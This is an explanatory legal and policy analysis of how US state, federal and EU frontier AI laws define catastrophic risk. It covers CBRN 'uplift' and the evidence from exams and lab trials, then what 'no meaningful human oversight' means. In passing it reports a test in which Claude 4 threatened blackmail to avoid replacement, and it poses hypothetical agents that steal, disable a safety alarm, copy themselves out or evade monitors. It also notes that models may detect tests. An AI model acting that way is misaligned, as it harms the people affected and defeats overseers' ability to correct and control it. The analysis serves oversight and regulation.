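The FRONTIER Act, in the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, copies most of the state definition, including all three exclusions, but its weapons clause covers cyber weapons. It could therefore apply to the hacker who attacks hospitals with a model's help, though the bill does not define a cyber weapon. The clause also replaces "creation" with "development", which more naturally includes early research and design.

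The larger change is from "expert-level" help to help that is "not publicly available". Under the federal wording, even fairly simple advice can qualify if nobody else offers it. But the words "other than a foundation model" appear only in the separate exclusion for information, not in this clause. A developer could therefore argue that assistance is publicly available if a free chatbot, perhaps even its own, already provides it. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the clause's purpose. Congress could resolve the problem by adding the same words to the clause.

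In another federal proposal, in the 2026 Congressional Record published by GovInfo, the question is whether AI could "substantially facilitate the development or deployment" of a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon. That wording uses neither "expert-level" nor "publicly available". Someone must still decide how much help is substantial, but the focus is on the effect on the attacker, which is what uplift measures.

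The European wording is the broadest. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the CBRN risk in a sample framework as one of "enabling" attacks or accidents. Unlike the American clauses, this would cover a leak that a model's bad advice could cause at a legitimate laboratory where nobody was making a weapon. The Code also counts significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they could do. Signatories are to resolve doubts about the scope of its list in good faith, according to the probability and severity of harm, under a recital in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

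### Four cases

In each of these cases, the wording "reaches" a danger if the developer must address that danger in its framework. The first three cases assume that an attack could foreseeably harm more than 50 people.

**A model gathers scattered public facts into a plan.** The state wording probably covers this. Selecting the right facts from hundreds of papers and putting the steps in order used to require an expert. The committee cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and provide detailed protocols for producing them. Much of that material was presumably already in the scientific literature, and the chatbots assembled it. The public information exclusion would apply only if someone had published a substantially similar plan.

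The FRONTIER wording probably covers it too, but besides invoking the exclusion, the developer could argue that the model only did a literature search, a service anyone can get. The better answer is that no public service offers to turn the results into a weapons plan.

**A model corrects a novice's mistakes.** The federal wording is stronger here. The man with the biology degree describes his failed experiment, and the model finds the error. A textbook may explain the general principle, but none diagnoses his experiment, so the help is not publicly available unless help from other chatbots counts as public.

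The state wording covers difficult corrections, for which a novice would otherwise need an experienced colleague, but it may not cover easy ones. If he has mislabelled a sample or misread a unit, any second-year student could correct him, and it would be odd to call that expert-level assistance. Yet an easy mistake can stop a novice as completely as a hard one. A developer could reasonably answer that the whole conversation should count, in which case a hundred simple corrections might amount to the supervision an expert gives a trainee. The statute does not specify whether to assess answers individually or together.

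**A model helps a trained expert work faster.** Neither text requires the user to be a novice, though the committee seems to have had novices in mind when it explained the state wording. If the model solves a design problem that the expert couldn't, both texts cover that help. If it tidies her notes and writes routine code, probably neither does, even though this might save her months, because that help is neither expert-level nor hard to get elsewhere.

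Causation is the other difficulty, since the expert might have succeeded without the model. Suppose the model raises the expert's chance of success from 30% to 40% and the novice's from 2% to 3%. If the expert succeeds, there is a one in four chance that the model made the difference, compared with one in three for the novice. But the model added ten percentage points of risk by helping the expert and only one by helping the novice. A test based on whether the attacker needed the model would therefore treat the more dangerous help as less serious. Courts could avoid that result under "materially contribute" if they consider how much risk the model added. Help that speeds up the work can also add risk, because the police have less time to discover the plot.

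**An attack injures 40 people.** Both texts apply the same threshold to the harm the attack could have caused, so the result is the same under both. If the model helped make a poison that could never have harmed more than a few dozen people, the risk was not catastrophic, however expert the help, unless the attack could also have caused over $1 billion in property damage. If the weapon could foreseeably have killed hundreds but a change in the wind prevented those deaths, the risk was catastrophic from the start, and the developer should have addressed it.

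It is less clear whether the developer must then report the attack. All these texts count "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as a reportable incident. That could include 40 injuries from a weapon that could have killed hundreds, but it could also be read to mean that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only once there are more than 50 casualties. The other reportable incidents involve access to or theft of the model's weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers, and none of these covers a chatbot that answered a customer's questions. A developer that preferred the narrower reading could therefore choose not to report the attack.

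## How can anyone tell whether a model gives dangerous weapons help?

Nobody can test this directly, because doing so would mean carrying out an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that there have been no model-assisted attacks on the scale developers fear, so there are no past cases to learn from. Evaluators instead set the model exam questions, ask experts to draw dangerous material out of it, or run trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't. The trials come closest to measuring uplift, but the largest one in a laboratory used models from mid-2025, and too few participants finished for it to show whether the models made a material difference.

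### Exams and red-teaming

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In spring 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

Exams are quick to repeat, so a developer can run them on every new model. Low scores used to be good evidence of safety, because a model that knew less than a specialist was unlikely to give expert-level help. Models now beat experts on most of these exams, and METR (2026) concludes that exams alone can no longer rule out the risk. But high scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, because an expert wrote each question and included the relevant details. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe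 it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get dangerous material out of the model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, pointed out a weakness in a transit system, and added steps he had not requested. One such conversation is enough to prove that a model can produce the material.

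Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. The first claim is also a legal defence, because the state laws exclude public information. Red-teamers can't test that claim unless someone also tries to get the same plan from a search engine. Relman could also recognise a good answer, which a novice might not be able to do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

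Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the comparison with real equipment. In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI models. Participants had to find their own protocols and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

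The tasks imitated rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models looked more useful on individual tasks, where the group with models had higher success rates on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 succeeded compared with 42 of 76, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

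Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that novices with an AI model are 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, then by this estimate about 28 would complete it with an AI model, but the number could be as low as 15 or as high as 52.

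### Did the models contribute materially?

The trial doesn't show whether models helped or hindered people. On the main measure, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. At the internet group's success rate, about 5 of 77 people would finish. The interval is consistent with models lowering that number to about 1 or raising it to about 13.

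Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead, at 6 of 77. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

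The pooled analysis estimated that using a model multiplied success on the three core tasks together by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1.32 is right, about one in four people who succeeded with a model would have failed without it. At the top of the interval, the share would be more than half, which is enough to meet the ordinary civil test of causation. At the bottom, the models would have reduced success.

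The same analysis gave a 78% probability that the models helped at all with the core tasks. A claimant's lawyer could cite that figure in a civil case, but it does not show that the models helped materially, and a court might distrust an analysis that the researchers designed only after seeing how few people had finished. A developer that cited "4 against 5" as proof of safety would have an equally weak argument.

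Going from laboratory tasks to a weapon is also difficult because an attacker has to succeed at every step in turn, as Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, so Olvera argues that help with some of them leaves the odds extremely low. But the effect depends on how many steps the model helps with. If it makes success 1.42 times as likely at two of the seven, the overall chance rises from 0.8% to 1.6%, and if it does so at all seven, to 9%. Even the smaller increase doubles the attacker's chance, which a court might well consider material.

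The trial also differed from a real attempt. The researchers made the task easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the work. But participants could use the models only during sessions, which may have limited how much the models helped, and 40% of those who had models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses what went wrong in the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces of DNA, yet only 12 assembled them correctly, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable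 method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the 29 who did use the right pieces and method may have been the more careful participants. Still, it means a better model could raise the success rate without anyone becoming more skilled with their hands.

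### Results from other trials

On computer-based tasks, models of the same generation appeared to help far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The tasks involved no lab work, so this result shows uplift in knowledge and analysis, which are only part of what an attacker needs.

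In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a trial covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Non-experts wrote plans for attacks with at least 100 casualties, using either a model or public tools such as a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted the model's advantage over public tools, or uplift, as material only if it was both statistically significant and of meaningful size.

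By that standard, they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Yet some of the model-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction. The state laws require both expert-level assistance and a material contribution, and this trial suggests that a model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. An expert-quality explanation may add little if a novice can't use it or can write a similar plan with a search engine.

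The definition of a novice also affects what the result means. For the biological part, Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a biology degree, which would have ruled out the man from the first section. Their result is therefore weak evidence about him, although he resembles the person developers describe in their own thresholds.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a still newer but much weaker trial. Twenty people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic influenza virus, half using Reflection's model, Beam, and half a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

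That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Ten people are too few to rule out a model that would help one novice in twenty, which would be a lot for a product with millions of users. A developer could also show that its model is no worse than Kimi K3 even if both gave substantial help. Matching a rival is no defence under the state laws. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, but there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

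### The thresholds developers set for themselves

The danger thresholds that developers write into their frameworks do much of the work that a legal definition would otherwise do.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. Anthropic has two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. In September 2026 it described CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

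| Threshold | Who receives the help | What it is for | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Someone with a basic technical background | A known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | A known chemical or biological weapon | Meaningful |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Anyone who lacks rare experts | A novel chemical or biological weapon | Enough to replace those experts |
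| State laws | Anyone | Any CBRN weapon, if the harm could be large enough | "Expert-level", with a material contribution |

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 excludes the chatbots that have appeared since. The state laws do much the same with the words "other than a foundation model".

None of the three company thresholds in the table covers radiological weapons, the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift. A developer that tested only against these thresholds could miss a danger that the state definition includes.

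A developer can treat a threshold as reached without proof that it has been. Hindustan Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. This is sensible when the evidence is as uncertain as the laboratory trial's. But a developer's announcement that it "treats" a model as dangerous does not mean that anyone has measured the danger.

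Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much room for judgement remains. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

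Both statements can be true. A model could save a well-funded team months of work yet be unable to replace the experts the team would need to make a novel weapon. But the state definition requires neither a novel weapon nor the replacement of an expert. If Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help a capable team make a known weapon, that may well be expert-level assistance that materially contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic would then have to address the risk in its framework even though the model is below CB-2. This would be true even if the released model had safeguards, because the definition also covers a stored model that a thief could steal and run without them.

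Anthropic reached the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". No outside body has to agree with such a judgement before a release, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of expert teams that could test it. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

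### What makes the evidence hard for a regulator to use

The most informative results may be too dangerous to publish, because a report that listed which questions a model answered correctly, and how, could guide an attacker. California therefore lets developers redact their published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity and trade secrets. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A reader of the public version may see the conclusion that a model is below a threshold without the evidence for it. In a review cited by Gupta and colleagues, no developer's report on chemical and biological tests met all the criteria of a proposed reporting standard, so secrecy is probably not the only reason that outsiders can't compare the reports.

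A more technical problem is weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best work through good prompts, suitable tools or further training. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the virology exam, assisted novices scored 28%, about half of what the latest models later scored alone. A trial therefore measures the model and the user's skill together, so its result can become out of date as people get better at using the same model.

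Models may also detect that they are being tested, as the California expert group warned. This is especially likely in exams, because the questions are easy to identify as a test. Long trials probably have less of this problem, because a novice who asks for help over eight weeks in a laboratory looks more like an ordinary user.

Safeguards can also make it hard to tell what a model is able to do. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models on choosing and running specialised software for biological design. The models with private weights often refused, or a filter blocked the request. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that request, but not whether the model could have done the task. An evaluator who scores refusals as wrong answers could therefore mistake a dangerous model with a good filter for an incapable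 one.

A regulator needs two separate tests, and their results may be very different. The first should remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do, which is what matters if someone steals it. The second should leave the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to get around. Hong and colleagues did the first kind of test. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

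Even a perfect trial could finish too late to inform a model's release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. METR suggests running detailed trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers can run on each model. That works if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but not for an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall.

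### What governments can examine

Governments have an advantage over outside researchers because much of what is known about nuclear weapons design is classified. A company may have no lawful way to check whether its model's answer is correct, but a government laboratory can check it. However, the legal right to test a model differs widely between jurisdictions.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no statutory basis, so it relies on developers agreeing to provide models for testing before release. In December 2025 it reported that major models could reliably generate protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. In November 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million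 from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Up to two-thirds of its money could therefore come from the companies with the most to lose from bad findings.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, also relies on voluntary agreements. It can examine whatever a developer agrees to show it, which can include an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. But a developer can refuse, or allow too little time for a useful test, without breaking any law.

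Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through its interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, and using them well will require specialists in biology and weapons whom other evaluators also want to hire.

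California's SB 53 does not give any state agency the right to test a model. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In an investigation, the attorney general can subpoena documents, including the unredacted test results that developers must keep. These results could show whether the developer described its findings honestly, which is much easier to prove than how much the model would help an attacker.

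## What does "no meaningful human oversight" mean in these laws?

California, New York and Illinois use "no meaningful human oversight" only to define a risk, not to require that somebody watch what a model does. Besides expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, their shared definition of catastrophic risk covers two kinds of behaviour by the model itself. One is "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The other is evading the control of the developer or user. None of the three laws defines meaningful oversight, so a disaster might fall outside the first clause if an employee approved everything the agent did without reading it.

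### A phrase inside a definition

A company does not break SB 53 merely by leaving an agent running overnight with nobody watching. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the company's framework must describe how it approaches catastrophic risk from its own use of models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That wording implies that some oversight exists but doesn't require any. The company would be in breach only if its framework had promised that an engineer would watch. By comparison, the committee's *SB 833* describes a bill that does place requirements on "oversight personnel" at state agencies that run critical infrastructure.

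Because the clause covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight", a strict reading of "meaningful" makes it broader. If a person must do more before their oversight counts, more conduct falls under the clause and a developer has more risks to address. A developer that wants a short framework therefore has an incentive to argue that almost any human presence is meaningful.

The wording also helps developers, because "no oversight, intervention, or supervision" ordinarily means that all three are absent, so a developer needs to point to only one. If an engineer watches an agent closely but never steps in, the agent is supervised and its conduct is outside the clause.

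### How the wording changed

| Text | Human involvement | Conduct covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it causes injury, death or property loss |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | "limited human intervention" | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony |
| First RAISE Act (repealed) | "no meaningful human intervention" | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
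| State laws in force or enacted | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | Same as the state laws |

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" narrowed the California text. If an owner checks on an agent once a day, human oversight is limited, but a court could still find it meaningful. The FRONTIER Act omits the word "supervision", which might make it slightly broader than the state laws, though a court could easily treat supervision as a kind of oversight.

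Lawyers have described the phrase inconsistently. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) both describe New York's original test as "limited human intervention". Both may rely on an earlier print of the bill, since they also mention the developer's "creation" of a model, a word missing from the version that passed. Davis Wright Tremaine shortens the Illinois clause to an "unsupervised" attack or crime. A supervisor who is present but pays no attention provides limited oversight, yet few people would call the agent unsupervised, so the choice of paraphrase could change the outcome of a case.

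California made a larger change to how its bill treated cyberattacks. In July 2025 the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", regardless of human involvement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September legislators had moved cyberattacks into the clause on unsupervised conduct and deleted "assist". The committee listed the narrower definitions among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

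### Crimes without a criminal

Theft requires an intention to steal, and murder requires malice. There is no accepted way to establish whether a model intends anything, so a clause about models that commit crimes might never have applied. The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" avoid this problem because they require a court to imagine a person who did the same things.

The committee's September analysis mentions a test that shows how this works. Researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. A person who carried out that threat would commit extortion. It doesn't matter whether the model wanted to survive or was continuing a familiar kind of story. (Blackmailing one engineer would be nowhere near the threshold for a catastrophe, of course.)

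Intention still matters under this device, because the imaginary human needs a state of mind. Suppose an agent sends money to the wrong account after misreading a number. A person who made that mistake would not be a thief. If the agent invents a supplier and bills customers for goods that don't exist, a jury would infer dishonesty from the pattern, as it does with human defendants. Cases between these two are difficult because theft by false pretense requires a knowing lie, and language models often state falsehoods with no apparent purpose. The laws don't specify how much of the model's training data or instructions the imaginary human would know.

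Cyberattacks are simpler because the clause covers them whether or not they would be crimes. But the California law's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, do not include "cyberattack". A company could argue that the word excludes an authorised test against its own servers, which seems right. It could also argue that the exclusion still applies if the test spreads to someone else's servers, though that seems wrong.

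The list of crimes is short, but New York's first text, in AGORA's copy, covered any crime in the state's penal law that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", as well as soliciting or aiding one. New York probably borrowed this from SB 1047, which had almost the same words. The wording fitted New York badly because the state's penal law grades guilt as intentional, knowing, reckless or criminally negligent. The text left out "knowing" and used "gross negligence" instead of "criminal negligence".

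A list of named crimes avoids that confusion, but it leaves out manslaughter, arson, kidnapping and deliberate damage to property. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant switches off an alarm to meet a production target, and the resulting leak kills 120 people. A human who did this recklessly might be guilty of manslaughter, but in California it would be murder only if the person consciously disregarded the danger to life. A developer would argue that the agent's records contain no evidence of such disregard. New York's original text would have covered the deaths whether the crime was manslaughter or murder. The current laws might not cover them unless the agent had to hack the alarm or evade someone's control.

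### Evading control

The control clause can apply even when there is no crime and humans are overseeing the system. Suppose an agent copies itself to an outside server while engineers watch and try to stop it. Their efforts are arguably meaningful intervention, so the clause on unsupervised conduct may not apply, but the agent is plainly evading control. The risk must still be one of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, so an escaped model that does nothing harmful, and could not foreseeably cause harm on that scale, is not a catastrophic risk.

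New York's original act had no such clause in its definition of critical harm, although it required developers to describe how they tested for evasion. The amended act, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's wording.

"Evading" suggests that the model itself does something to get around a limit, such as disabling a monitor or hiding its actions. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, or a thief steals a model and runs it, that person has evaded the developer's control, and the model has done as it was told. The clause therefore fits a model that disobeys much better than one that follows a criminal's orders. A developer could accept that its safeguards are easy to defeat and still deny that its model evades control.

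### Tests from the debate over autonomous weapons

People concerned about autonomous weapons have debated a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", since 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for such control over individual attacks. The group argued that a soldier does not really control a weapon if he presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation. In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), it called for predictable technology, accurate information for the operator, enough time to judge and intervene, and accountability for the result.

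For a person supervising an AI agent, this suggests four practical tests:

- knowledge of what the agent is doing
- time to react before the harm is done
- authority to overrule the agent
- a working means of stopping it

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account, with two conditions, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one of those people to understand what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system operate, and a trained operator watching a poorly understood system could still lack meaningful control over it.

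The practical tests fit the state laws better because oversight, intervention and supervision are things people do while a system acts, whereas control can come from how they designed it. The philosophical account could exclude cases that the clause seems meant to cover. If a thief's AI agent carries out his plan exactly, the theft traces back to a person who understood what he was doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably deny that greed is a relevant moral reason, but a defence lawyer might cite only the tracing part of their theory to argue that the theft was under meaningful human control.

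### Four cases

Applying the four tests to some typical arrangements gives these results, assuming in each case that the harm could be large enough.

| Case | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to stop | Inside the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user orders a theft and walks away | Of the aim only | No | Yes | Not while away | Probably |
| A supervisor approves every batch unread | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
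| A monitor records an attack that nobody watches | No | No | Nobody to use it | Nobody to use it | Yes |
| A person directs a cyberattack step by step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The clause probably still applies when a user orders the theft and then leaves the agent to work alone. A developer could argue that the order was itself a human intervention, but a person sets the goal of nearly every agent in use today, so on that reading the clause would cover almost nothing. The committee explained the clause by saying that frontier models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting", which surely describes a single instruction followed by hours of independent work. New York's first text used separate wording in its list of safety incidents for behaviour "other than at the request of a user". This suggests that its drafters distinguished acting without a request from acting without intervention,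 although the legislature has since repealed the text.

A bank's agent submits payments in batches of 500, and an employee approves each batch after four seconds without reading it. Spending ten seconds on each payment would take her 83 minutes. She has the authority to refuse a batch, a working button to do so and as much time as she wants, but she doesn't know that the agent has begun stealing from customers. The developer would argue that she could have known. A prosecutor would reply that the clause concerns the oversight that the agent's conduct actually received, and that it received none. Her position is similar to that of the soldier with the fire button, except that he may have had no chance to find out more.

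Suppose software logs every step of an attack, and an engineer reads the log after the attack has finished. Neither the logging nor the later reading is human oversight of the attack. That could change if the software alerted an engineer on call. If she needs 15 minutes to respond, she can stop most of an attack that takes an hour, but none of an attack that a faster model finishes in five minutes. The same arrangement could therefore be meaningful oversight of one model but not of its successor.

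When a hacker directs the model himself, as in an attack that shuts down hospitals, the attack falls outside the "no meaningful human oversight" clause. The July draft of SB 53 would have covered it. Public descriptions of the laws can obscure this limit. Emanuel Chris Welch's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, a statement from the Speaker of the Illinois House, lists "AI-assisted violent crimes" among the harms that the act addresses. But the definition does not cover a model that only assists a human criminal, except in the case of CBRN weapons.

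In real attacks, people may direct some steps and leave the rest to the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. If they decided which targets to break into and what to steal, they probably intervened meaningfully. The clause might therefore not cover an attack in which the model did most of the work.

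### The token supervisor

The bank employee's involvement lets the developer argue that the law doesn't cover the theft. Without her, the clause would plainly apply, and the customers would lose just as much money. If that argument works, a company can reduce its legal exposure by paying someone to click a button.

The argument is weaker when a developer writes its framework. The definition covers any foreseeable risk from a model, and a developer that sells to thousands of customers can foresee that some will let the model run unsupervised, so it can't rely on one bank's employee. A token supervisor helps the developer more with models it runs itself, since it decides who watches them. A token supervisor also helps more after an incident, when the developer must decide whether the harm came from a catastrophic risk and so needs reporting.

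Developers' best argument comes from the legislative history. California's drafters replaced "limited" with "no meaningful", so a court that treats poor supervision as no supervision may seem to be restoring the word they removed. Courts are also reluctant to penalise a company for misreading a vague phrase, even when the penalty is only civil.

A court could answer that limited oversight differs from meaningless oversight. A supervisor who reads one payment in ten exercises limited oversight and might catch a theft, while one who reads none would catch it only by luck. The change of wording can exclude the first supervisor from the clause without excluding the second. If it excluded both, "meaningful" would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a word with no effect.

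The purpose of the clause supports the same reading. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* described the danger behind the first RAISE Act as "automated crime", and a theft is still automated if someone clicks a button to approve it without reading what it says. It also makes sense to exclude conduct that a human really supervises, because prosecutors can usually charge that human. They can't charge the bank employee with theft, because she didn't know about it, so her presence leaves the same gap as if nobody had been there.

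The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes a bill that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But a company may still be able to narrow its duties under SB 53 by saying that a human was in charge.

New York's Department of Financial Services could define meaningful oversight by rule, as it could define "expert-level". A rule could treat oversight as meaningful only if a person knew enough about the agent's conduct to judge it and had the time, authority and means to stop it. The bank employee would fail that test for not knowing enough. A developer would then need evidence of what its supervisors read and how long they took, and an approval log that shows 500 payments every four seconds would count against the developer.

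## Which laws require that a human can step in?

The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to build certain AI systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. It covers only listed uses, such as hiring and border control, and will not apply until December 2027. South Korea has had a less detailed rule in force since January 2026. China lets individuals refuse some automated decisions, and from July 2027 California will require a human check on dismissals that rely mainly on software. None of these rules clearly covers a general-purpose agent like those that attacked Hugging Face.

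Unlike the American frontier laws, a law that requires human oversight must specify who owes the duty, what the overseer must be able to do, and whether someone must act at a particular moment.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Suppose the bank whose agent submits payments in batches also buys an AI system to assess loan applications. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the system's developer, which the Act calls the provider, must comply with Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the article's five paragraphs as of July 2026.

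Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, so a log that somebody reads afterwards is not enough by itself.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a loan officer skipping the review that the instructions call for.

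Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the bank to take, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the loan officer must be able to do:

- **Understand** what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies.
- **Resist over-reliance**, by staying aware that people tend to accept a machine's output automatically. The Act calls this automation bias.
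- **Interpret** the output correctly, for instance by knowing what a score of 640 means.
- **Override** the system, by ignoring or reversing a result or by not using the system at all.
- **Stop** it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

The last ability is harder to provide for an agent than for a machine tool. If an agent has closed a customer's old account but not yet opened the new one, stopping it immediately could leave her without an account. To make sure the agent stops in a safe state, the provider would have to plan where it can stop and how it undoes unfinished work.

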